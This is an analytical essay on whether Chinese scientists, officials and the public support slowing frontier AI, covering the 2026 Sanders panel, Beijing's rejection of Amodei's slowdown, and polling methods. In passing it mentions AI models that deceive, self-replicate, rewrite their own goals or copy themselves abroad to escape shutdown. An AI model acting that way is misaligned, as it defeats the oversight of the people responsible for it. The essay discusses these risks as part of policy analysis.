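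This explains why the government tolerates the scientists' statements better than it explains why they made them. Yao and his colleagues did not have to endorse international audits of Chinese rules, or compulsory registration that would cover Chinese open models. If they had only wanted to please the government, they could have signed something vaguer. Most plausibly, they mean what they say, and the state lets them say it because it has not yet had to give anything up.

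Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if following the scientists' advice meant giving something up, for example if Chinese regulators held back a powerful open model because it had failed a safety test. Until then, they must judge mostly by what the scientists say. Dong, a Chinese researcher, seems to share that dissatisfaction with relying on words. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Fu Ying's centre, Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more damaging to those who attempt it.

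### Criticism by name

The signatories rarely single anyone out. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not name any laboratory, Chinese or foreign. The London declaration names China once, together with the United States, as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. In the published excerpts of his interview, Zeng did not mention any company, and the only Chinese policies he discussed were ones he admired. Lao Dongyan, the law professor whose posts the authorities deleted, had objected to a specific government plan.

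Criticism may be more likely to appear in test results than in open letters, because a scientist can criticise a model's maker without saying so, by reporting that the model failed. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed body with several researchers on the IDAIS lists, published an assessment of 18 leading models against warning thresholds for dangers such as self-replication and deception. Zeng's institute in Beijing also appears to test Chinese models.

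On the five tests, these scientists score much as Velikhov and Chazov did, with some differences in their favour. They are not independent, since the state employs most of them and the party can influence their careers. They are very visible abroad, and Zeng and Xue joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. They have good access to decision-makers. Their personal risk is hard to judge from outside, but Yao has given stark warnings for years and is still a dean.

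Chinese scientists are weakest at criticizing their own government, though they do better than the Soviet insiders did. Before 1985 Velikhov publicly attacked American weapons, whereas Yao has signed a demand that would stop both Chinese and American companies. A Western campaigner can fairly cite Yao as a prominent scientist in China who wants limits on both sides, but not as a critic of China's own AI policy.

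## Chinese experts in the 2026 argument over slowing AI

In March 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on new AI data centres. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the ban "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. On 29 April Sanders included two Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, in a panel at the Capitol on the danger of losing control of AI. They joined by video from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, scientists at North American universities.

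### What Zeng and Xue said

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript. Sanders began by asking whether people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity were exaggerating. Zeng did not think so, and said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, or scientific evidence that it could be done. He also said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Xue did not correct him. If that is right, the call's prominent Chinese supporters include Zeng and Xue as well as Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Peng.

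Zeng thought people could lose control of AI by handing decisions to it. They could also fail to notice in time that they needed to step in, because the systems work too fast and their behaviour is hard to read. He added that completely safe AI might be impossible, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. This goes further than their theorems, which rule out a general method for settling every mathematical question or predicting every program, but not a proof that one particular system is safe. He advised making AI as safe as possible before moving on, which is sensible whether or not complete safety is possible.

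He was more hopeful than Krueger about the distant future, and thought superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic" if people designed it differently and treated other species better. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he told the audience. As in his *China Daily* interview, he objected to superintelligence, not to the models companies were already selling.

Near the end, Zeng asked for "a very independent role from scientists to tell the truth to the world". He contrasted speaking from science with speaking from "benefit", and pointed out that all four guests worked in science or science policy. He apparently meant independence from companies. He did not mention independence from governments, which an American critic would have wanted him to address because the Beijing city government supports his institute.

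Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue described the approach as "agile" and "adaptive". He said regulators act quickly and accept that their first rules will have gaps, which they fix later. They try to work with companies to identify risks instead of playing cat and mouse with them, and they avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. China began with general principles, followed them with laws on data and cybersecurity, and then issued rules for particular technologies such as generative AI. Xue also mentioned the companies' voluntary safety commitments. He conceded that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there" but said it had supported China's progress in AI "in a balanced way".

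Xue also disputed the adversary objection's premise that the United States and China were in an AI race. He called this an "inaccurate narrative" because an unexpected innovation from elsewhere could overtake both countries. He thought the real race was a global one to build the best model that was also safe. He wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" where they could cooperate despite their rivalry, starting with safety standards.

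This was a weak answer to the objection, because an American who feared falling behind China would not feel better on learning that a third country might win the race. Xue would have helped Sanders more by describing a case in which Chinese regulators had held back a powerful model because it was dangerous, but he gave no such example.

### The attacks on the panel

Fox News (2026) accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" before the guests had spoken. It cited the party's funding of Tsinghua University, where Xue teaches, and both men's membership of a national committee backed by the science ministry. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thought Sanders's worries about AI were overstated but fair to raise. He objected to discussing them with a foreign adversary. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders was offering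 Chinese experts "a seat at the table" when China had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Pekingnology quotes his post and a *Washington Post* editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". The editorial described Zeng and Xue as making the case for UN guardrails, which was a loose summary. Xue had mentioned the UN's efforts, but as part of an international response that he called fragmented and not very effective.

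Bessent worried more that China would help write the rules than that it would race ahead while America held back, which is the usual objection about adversaries. A Chinese promise to slow down would not have addressed his concern, because negotiating that promise would have given China a say in the rules.

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This was a good defence of holding the meeting, and it looked stronger in May, when Bessent's own government discussed AI guardrails in Beijing. But it did not address whether China would restrain itself. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* quotes a post from the day after his reply, in which Sanders returned to the danger of AI and asked how anyone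 could ignore the warnings of leading scientists.

The guests partly answered the objection. Both were well-connected experts who said that people in China took the loss of human control seriously, and one of them wanted superintelligence stopped everywhere. But neither man could speak for the Chinese government or criticise it freely, and Fox News based its story on their state posts. Western disarmament campaigners had faced similar attacks for meeting Soviet officials. A critic of the Chinese government would have been harder to attack on these grounds, but could not have explained how Chinese regulators think.

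### A slowdown with chip controls

The next attempt came from an American company on 12 September, when Amodei proposed his three-step slowdown. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would "require cooperation with China". But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed his call for a slower pace.

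Beijing responded within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state newspaper *Global Times* that acknowledged the essay might appear to be about global security but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. He wanted all parties to work together.

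The proposal came at a bad time, a few days after three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

Amodei's own government did not support him either. Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and before meeting Xi later that month he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. So the Chinese government was turning down an American company's idea, and Trump was not offering to slow down in return.

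### Two summits

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Neither side agreed to slow AI development, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

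They met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Trump's announcement the next day that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI there, and in early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

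An incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent, a warning could help Americans protect their computers and keep them from mistaking the agent for a deliberate attack. But governments can exchange such warnings while developing AI as fast as they like. The two summits therefore show that China was willing to discuss the dangers but left open whether it would accept limits.

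### The spy chief's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's internet regulator. It came out a day after Amodei's, so Chen probably did not write it as a reply. His ministry runs foreign espionage and much of the domestic secret policing, so the essay is rare public evidence of what worries the people responsible for the party's security.

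金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists his six risks:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
3. Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users might leak data through foreign products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI could use export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
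5. Biased or opaque systems could disrupt society faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will control the battlefield.

None of Chen's six risks is AI that escapes everybody's control. He came closest when he warned about popular open-source agents, but his fear was that someone else could take over the user's device remotely. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, to illustrate the second risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

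Chen wanted closer security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research into computing chips and software. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers". Chen calls innovation the primary driving force of AI policy and security the baseline requirement (translated by Cowhig, 2026). None of this would slow Chinese laboratories, and more research into chips could speed them up.

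### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee treats the essay as the clearest evidence that the Chinese and American arguments are about different things. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with technological competition. Lee writes that Americans argue about safety versus speed, or how fast companies should make models more capable when nobody fully knows how to test or secure them. China's main argument, in Lee's account, is about control versus speed. The party wants people and companies to adopt AI quickly, but not if that weakens its control over information, data and public order.

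Lee roughly matches the two sides to parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration favour control. The main planning commission and the industry ministry favour speed, and are carrying out a plan to raise the use of AI agents and similar products above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials also want to show that their areas are adopting AI. The sides overlap, since the industry ministry helped issue the rules for labelling AI-generated content, and both sides answer to the party leadership.

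The distinction helps explain how Chinese regulation can be strict without slowing frontier AI development. A chatbot that says something forbidden about the Communist Party can put its developer out of business, so Chinese companies have a more immediate reason to prevent that than to prevent a model that might one day deceive its makers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises "AI safety" to a foreign audience may be thinking of censorship.

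Chinese officials may also worry less about losing control of AI because they trust the state to stop it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible. That might work against a system running in one Chinese data centre, but it would be much less effective against an agent that had copied itself abroad or whose misbehaviour nobody had noticed.

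There is good evidence against taking this reading too far. Chen's job is to look for enemies, so he would probably put them first on any list. The Cyberspace Administration's latest risk framework recognises loss of control, and Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports a view that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. On 16 November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

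But *Qiushi* did not call for slower development either. Lee therefore seems right about which Chinese bodies have power and what they do first, but understates how seriously the party now discusses the danger. Political control can also serve safety, since a government that can order a company to withdraw a chatbot over a political joke could order it to stop a dangerous training run if it decided to. An American slowdown would probably need new laws or an agreement among rival companies, while in China the harder part would be persuading the leadership.

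### Whether the chip demand caused the refusal

Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* often hearing that America cannot slow down because China won't. China turned down an offer in September, which seemed to confirm that it won't. But the offer included continued restrictions on its chips, and China might have responded differently to another offer.

In Amodei's plan, chip controls protected the lead that limited how far democracies could slow down. This answered the adversary objection for Americans, but Chinese officials could see it as an offer to stay behind, which made it the part of the plan that Beijing found easiest to attack.

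Anthropic has argued that a firm American lead makes successful safety talks with China more likely. A country that is behind may well prefer an agreement to losing a race, and in May Bessent credited the American lead with China's interest in guardrails. But such a country may also try to catch up, as Chen's call for more chip research suggests. In an interview with ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the difficulty from Beijing's side. If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it the chips for frontier AI, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

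The complaint about chip controls was sincere, since Chen listed them among his six risks in an essay mainly for Chinese readers. It was also convenient, because it let the foreign ministry reject the proposal without discussing whether AI was moving too fast.

China would probably have refused a pause even without the US chip restrictions. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, The News International, 2026). That objection is about who sets the terms, so it would remain even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), Lim also thinks Beijing mainly wants an equal part in setting the standards. A slowdown would have conflicted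 with China's plans to adopt AI widely too, although a country can spread existing models without training stronger ones.

Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Chan (2026) suggested a different approach in *How China became climate-pilled*. He argues that Chinese leaders came to believe for themselves that climate change is dangerous, and that they will act on AI safety only if they see it as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. His best evidence is that China is working hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, so reducing fuel imports cannot be its only motive. One weakness of the comparison is that China could cut emissions by building industries it wanted anyway, while slowing AI offers no similar reward.

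The chip demand made the refusal quicker and angrier but was probably not its main cause. It may have mattered more to Chinese scientists than to their government. Anyone in Beijing who endorsed Amodei's plan would also have endorsed American sanctions on Chinese laboratories. An offer to ease the controls in exchange for a slowdown that both sides could verify would be a fairer test of China's willingness to slow down.

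### The Hong Kong forum

By the time Chinese experts publicly debated a slowdown, the American companies had reported taking more steps to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises new essays that Amodei and Altman published on 30 November. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. He asked for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. He also wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

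Two days later the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore held a forum on governing AI. The *South China Morning Post* reported on 3 December that senior Chinese figures at the forum had rejected the calls to slow down. Kanchwala (2026) retells the newspaper's account in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

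"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He did not want regulators to hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

That exception could be broad. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and a system that builds its own successor might well go beyond its original design. If Gao meant his exception seriously, he and Amodei could agree to restrict the same systems even if they disagreed about slowing AI in general.

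Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and constant innovation. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also urged that companies be required to report incidents.

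Gong was right that Amodei and Altman have an interest in the rules. But Gao has one too, since his laboratory does AI research, and market forces consist largely of people with vested interests. His comparison with aviation also supports more restraint than he asked for. A new aircraft cannot carry passengers until a regulator approves it, and in 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Similar rules for AI would delay some models and withdraw others based on evidence about each model, whereas Amodei wants to limit the pace of development before anyone can say which model will fail.

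Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when one would cross the limits they had set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's position, because regulators cannot restrict only the systems that will exceed their design limits if even the developers cannot tell which ones those are. The natural remedies are to test every powerful model before release or to move more slowly. Xue does not draw that conclusion in either retelling of the *Post*'s report.

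### Who supported a slowdown afterwards

No prominent person in mainland China is known to have publicly supported Amodei's slowdown after the foreign ministry rejected it. Zeng's remark in *China Daily* about slowing down came closest, but it was about superintelligence, not an American plan. At the Hong Kong forum, the speakers whose views the foreign press reported either opposed a slowdown or stopped short of asking for one.

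Where speaking is risky, silence is weak evidence of disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of the scientists who signed the earlier warnings privately want frontier AI to slow down now, and that each has a 2% chance of saying so publicly within twelve weeks of the government's refusal. The chance that none of them speaks is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so silence would be likely even though all four agreed with Amodei. If each had a 30% chance of speaking, the chance of silence would fall to about 24%, and an observer who heard nothing could reasonably conclude that there were fewer supporters.

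The risk to a Chinese scientist of calling for slower AI is unknown, but it must have risen on 14 September. Until then she would have been offering advice on an open question, but afterwards she would have been contradicting the foreign ministry and agreeing with an American executive who wanted to keep chips from her colleagues. She might also have wanted slower AI on other terms and disliked the plan because of its chip restrictions.

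Gaps in Chinese news coverage are even weaker evidence. Two reports on the Hong Kong forum describe the hosts and the opening speeches but leave out the exchange about slowing down, although Gao and Gong had taken the government's side. One is *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, by 谢 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, and the other is a *People's Daily* report that appears in Legal Daily's *2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). If state media left out remarks that suited the government, the absence of a dissenting remark from their reports would not show that nobody made one.

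Gao's and Gong's statements are also limited evidence of private opinion, because they matched the official line. Xue's warning about limits that developers cannot foresee is more revealing.

Whatever the reason for the silence, American campaigners for Amodei's slowdown have no leading Chinese expert to quote in its favour, while opponents can quote Gao.

Companies' actions may be better evidence than scientists' silence. Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed both the call to prohibit superintelligence and the Beijing red line against AI improving itself without human approval. According to jacquesthibs, his company now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That could still respect the red line if people approved each step, but a company that wanted to slow down would be unlikely to choose this goal.

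## Chinese public opinion on AI and whether it can count

Most polls suggest that Chinese people are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. This does not obviously help American campaigners who have no leading Chinese expert to quote and could try citing ordinary Chinese people instead. Polls are one way to do that, because pollsters can ask thousands of people in private about things that few would raise in public.

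### What the newest surveys asked

The most optimistic figure comes from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025 and cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). More than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with under 45% of Americans. The Chinese share had risen by 9 percentage points since 2022. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have included them in its own reports, which would make them harder to check.

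The question was about products and services, so someone thinking of a chatbot or a map on her phone could agree with the statement and still fear superintelligence.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In China, 69% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 35% in the United States. Only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or seen some. At least 36% must have been both optimistic and concerned, since only 31% were outside the optimistic group.

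This survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, so the sample's makeup probably does not explain the whole gap between China and the United States.

S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of the internet users surveyed in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs. The Chinese seem to expect about as much disruption as Americans do, but to view AI more favorably.

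None of these questions was about slowing AI down or losing control of it. In 2026, the polling company Public First asked about a pause and found majority support in nearly every country it polled, but it did not poll China, as Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* points out. The best evidence on Chinese views of a pause is therefore two or three years old.

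### Popular rules and an unpopular pause

In 2023 Zeng Yi's research centre in Beijing asked Chinese respondents about the pause letter, which Zeng had signed. A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked a similar question of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in the country. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a few yuan. Their article also gives the results from Zeng's centre.

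| Who asked | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng's centre, 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% |
| Zeng's centre, 2023 | Pause all research on large AI models for six months | 5.65% |
| Zeng's centre, 2023 | Make a framework for ethics, safety and governance mandatory for every large model used in social services | 90.81% |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Pause development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35% (43% against) |
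| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Have the Chinese government regulate AI | 85% (6% against) |

Zeng had no reason to understate support for a pause, so his centre's result is fairly credible on that point. If each respondent could choose only one kind of pause, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the share among the students.

Part of the difference in support for rules and for a pause comes from the wording. Nobody told respondents what the rules would forbid, so one person could have imagined a ban on fake pornography and another a limit on training, and both would have said yes. A pause is more specific, and it has an obvious drawback for anyone looking forward to better models.

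The students' beliefs about the danger also gave them little reason to want a pause. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. When they ranked the likely causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Someone with these views can consistently want the government to regulate AI and see no need to stop it.

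The third reason is political: the Chinese government was already regulating AI, so a student who approved of regulation was agreeing with it, while a pause had no official support. Politics can't be the whole explanation, since Americans also prefer regulation to a pause. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of American adults wanted federal regulation and 51% wanted a pause. That difference was 19 points, compared with 50 among the Chinese students.

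The students' answer about cooperation was the most encouraging one for Western campaigners. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 percent agreed. Corvino and Li caution that this answer was also in line with government policy.

### Why so many people are optimistic

The simplest explanation is that people in China are used to drastic change, much of it brought by technology. Chinese scholars and business people quoted in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) attribute this to the country's rapid modernisation. AI is also already useful to people there. Most leading Chinese models are free, and patients can ask a medical chatbot instead of queuing at a hospital. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, thought dangers such as unemployment still felt remote.

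Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, begins its explanation with differences in economic outlook and job prospects. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because youth unemployment in China is close to 17%. Memories of economic growth may matter more than present prospects, which would also explain why Indonesians, who live in a democracy, are about as excited about AI as the Chinese.

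Another possibility is that people trust the state to keep AI safe. Some parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, the share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, but Stanford HAI gives no figure for China. So the evidence for this explanation is mostly interviews and the students' enthusiasm for regulation.

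The state also affects what people know. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (September 2026) publicised the 69% figure and suggested that practical benefits, legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change might explain it. Someone who has read little else may be sincerely optimistic. Wang therefore warns against taking public acceptance of AI at face value.

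Media control has not stopped people from worrying, however. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster and the internet company Tencent, in which 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk attributes much of the enthusiasm to fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in the state sector, while people on the southern coast were growing rich. Many concluded that those who lost out had been too slow or too lazy to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people chase each new opportunity because they think there will not be another. In the 1990s that meant learning English. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses,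 and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed on their phones.

Reporting from 2026 supports parts of this. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes young professionals in Hangzhou teaching each other to use American coding tools, starting with how to get round OpenAI's block on China. The Star's *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* (2026) reports that Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, was laid off with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders.

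The essay argues that asking whether AI is beneficial cannot separate people who like it from people who think they have no choice. This is a fair criticism, but Ipsos also asked people how they felt. Chinese and Indonesian respondents were the most excited about AI. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents said it made them nervous, compared with 52% globally, and they were more hopeful than most about its effect on the job market. Fear of missing out therefore seems to explain the rush to learn AI better than it explains the poll results, where experience of growth probably matters most.

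If the essay is even partly right, though, opinion could change with the terms of a slowdown. A person who is afraid of being left behind has good reason to oppose a pause that applies only to her country, which is the adversary objection held by an individual instead of a government. She might welcome a pause that applied to everybody, because then nobody would get ahead of her.

### Counting hidden opinions

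All these surveys could also suffer from preference falsification, in which people give a safe answer in public or to a pollster instead of their real opinion. The students in Beijing answered anonymously, but they had to give their accounts on the messaging app WeChat to be paid, and a cautious student might have wondered who else would see that information.

A list experiment lets people admit to an opinion without revealing it individually. To find out how many people think China is developing its most powerful AI too fast, a researcher could randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which. The second group does the same with those four statements plus the one about AI. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average answers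 must come from the extra statement.

With invented numbers, the first group might average 2.10 and the second 2.45. The difference of 0.35 would mean that about 35% of people agree that China is going too fast. If only 20% agreed when asked directly, about 15% would be hiding their opinion.

This method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error around that 35% would be about 9 points either way, against 2 or 3 for the direct question. The method also depends on people counting honestly, and anyone who truthfully answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true for her. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them.

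Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used four such lists in an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. In Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did in the lists. They regard the list figures as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the lists either.

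Careless answers could account for some of the drop. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, which looks like 50% support for the extra statement. If 90% of people really supported the party but one in five answered at random, the experiment would show 82%. But more than 60% of respondents would have to answer at random to turn 90% into 65%. That is hard to believe, so much of the drop probably reflects real concealment.

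It is much less clear that people conceal their opinions about AI. There appears to be no list experiment on slowing AI in China. Most people in the 2018 survey told the state broadcaster that AI threatens their privacy, which is far safer to say than that they oppose the Communist Party. The students most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, even though the subject is sensitive in China, so they were not hiding every awkward opinion.

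If the Chinese concealed doubts about AI as much as doubts about the regime, the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks would be 25 points below the Ipsos figure, or about 60%, which is still well above the American level. So falsification on this scale could not account for Chinese optimism. But adding 25 points to the students' support for a pause would bring it to 60%, about what the pollster YouGov found in the United States in 2023. The full correction is probably too large for a question that few people in Beijing considered political in April 2024. It may be more realistic now that the foreign ministry has rejected a slowdown.

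A list experiment can reveal opinions that people are hiding, but not opinions they never formed because censors removed the articles that might have prompted them. It therefore would not show what people would think if they could read and argue freely.

### How opinion reaches the government

Chinese leaders do not need to win elections, but they want to avoid unrest, so they have reason to find out what people are angry about. Citizens can complain online, where officials watch for signs of trouble, or to petition offices at every level of government. They can also take an employer to arbitration or court.

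For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent 2,103 county governments requests for help from a supposedly unemployed citizen, to test what makes officials respond. Counties were considerably more likely to respond if the writer threatened to act together with others or to report the county to its superiors. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference. This suggests that officials pay attention to complaints that could cause them trouble, and that one person's polite worry about superintelligence would have little effect.

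Jobs are the AI issue most likely to cause such trouble. In January 2026 the state news agency reported that the government would publish a plan on AI and employment. On 23 October the State Council told local governments to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment" in industries that employ many people. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for so senior a body to call so unequivocally for slower adoption, but adds that policy still strongly favours spreading AI.

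The guidelines are the closest thing to a Chinese AI slowdown that public concern may have helped produce. Its influence is uncertain because Chinese economists had also been warning that AI could worsen the economy's existing problems. The guidelines address how fast factories and offices adopt AI, so a company could comply fully while training a much stronger model.

Public anger is unlikely to influence frontier development in the same way. A worker who loses her job to AI has a grievance, an employer to blame and colleagues in the same position. A model that a laboratory is still planning has not yet harmed anyone, so a petition office has no complaint to settle. This could change after a serious accident, especially one that officials could not keep quiet.

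### Whether a poll can answer the adversary objection

Poll results can't provide most of what campaigners want from a counterpart, such as someone who can speak at a meeting in London, take personal risks and answer follow-up questions. Public opinion is also a weak guide to what Beijing will do, because the government could sign an agreement that most Chinese people disliked or break one that they supported.

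Campaigners who rely on polls must also accept the ones that weaken their case. If 85% support for regulation is evidence that China would restrain itself, then 43% of elite students opposing a pause is evidence against it, which opponents of a slowdown could cite.

The polls are more useful against the claim that the Chinese public would never accept limits on AI. Large majorities wanted mandatory rules, and most of the students thought that safety required cooperation with the United States. Even allowing for people who were only repeating the official line, this suggests that Chinese leaders could agree to some limits without provoking much anger at home. There is no sign, however, that public opinion is pushing them to do so.

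Better questions would make the polls more informative. In March 2025 Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Nobody seems to have published a matching poll in China, asking whether people would accept slower AI development if the United States kept its lead, and whether they would if both countries slowed down. Respondents might still give politically safe answers, but political polls in China do not always produce uniform ones. After a survey of 2,506 mainland adults on Taiwan and trade, Yawei Liu, an expert on China, called their views "vibrant and varied" in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). If far more people accepted a joint slowdown than a slowdown by China alone, campaigners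 could at least show that many Chinese people share Americans' worry about the other side.
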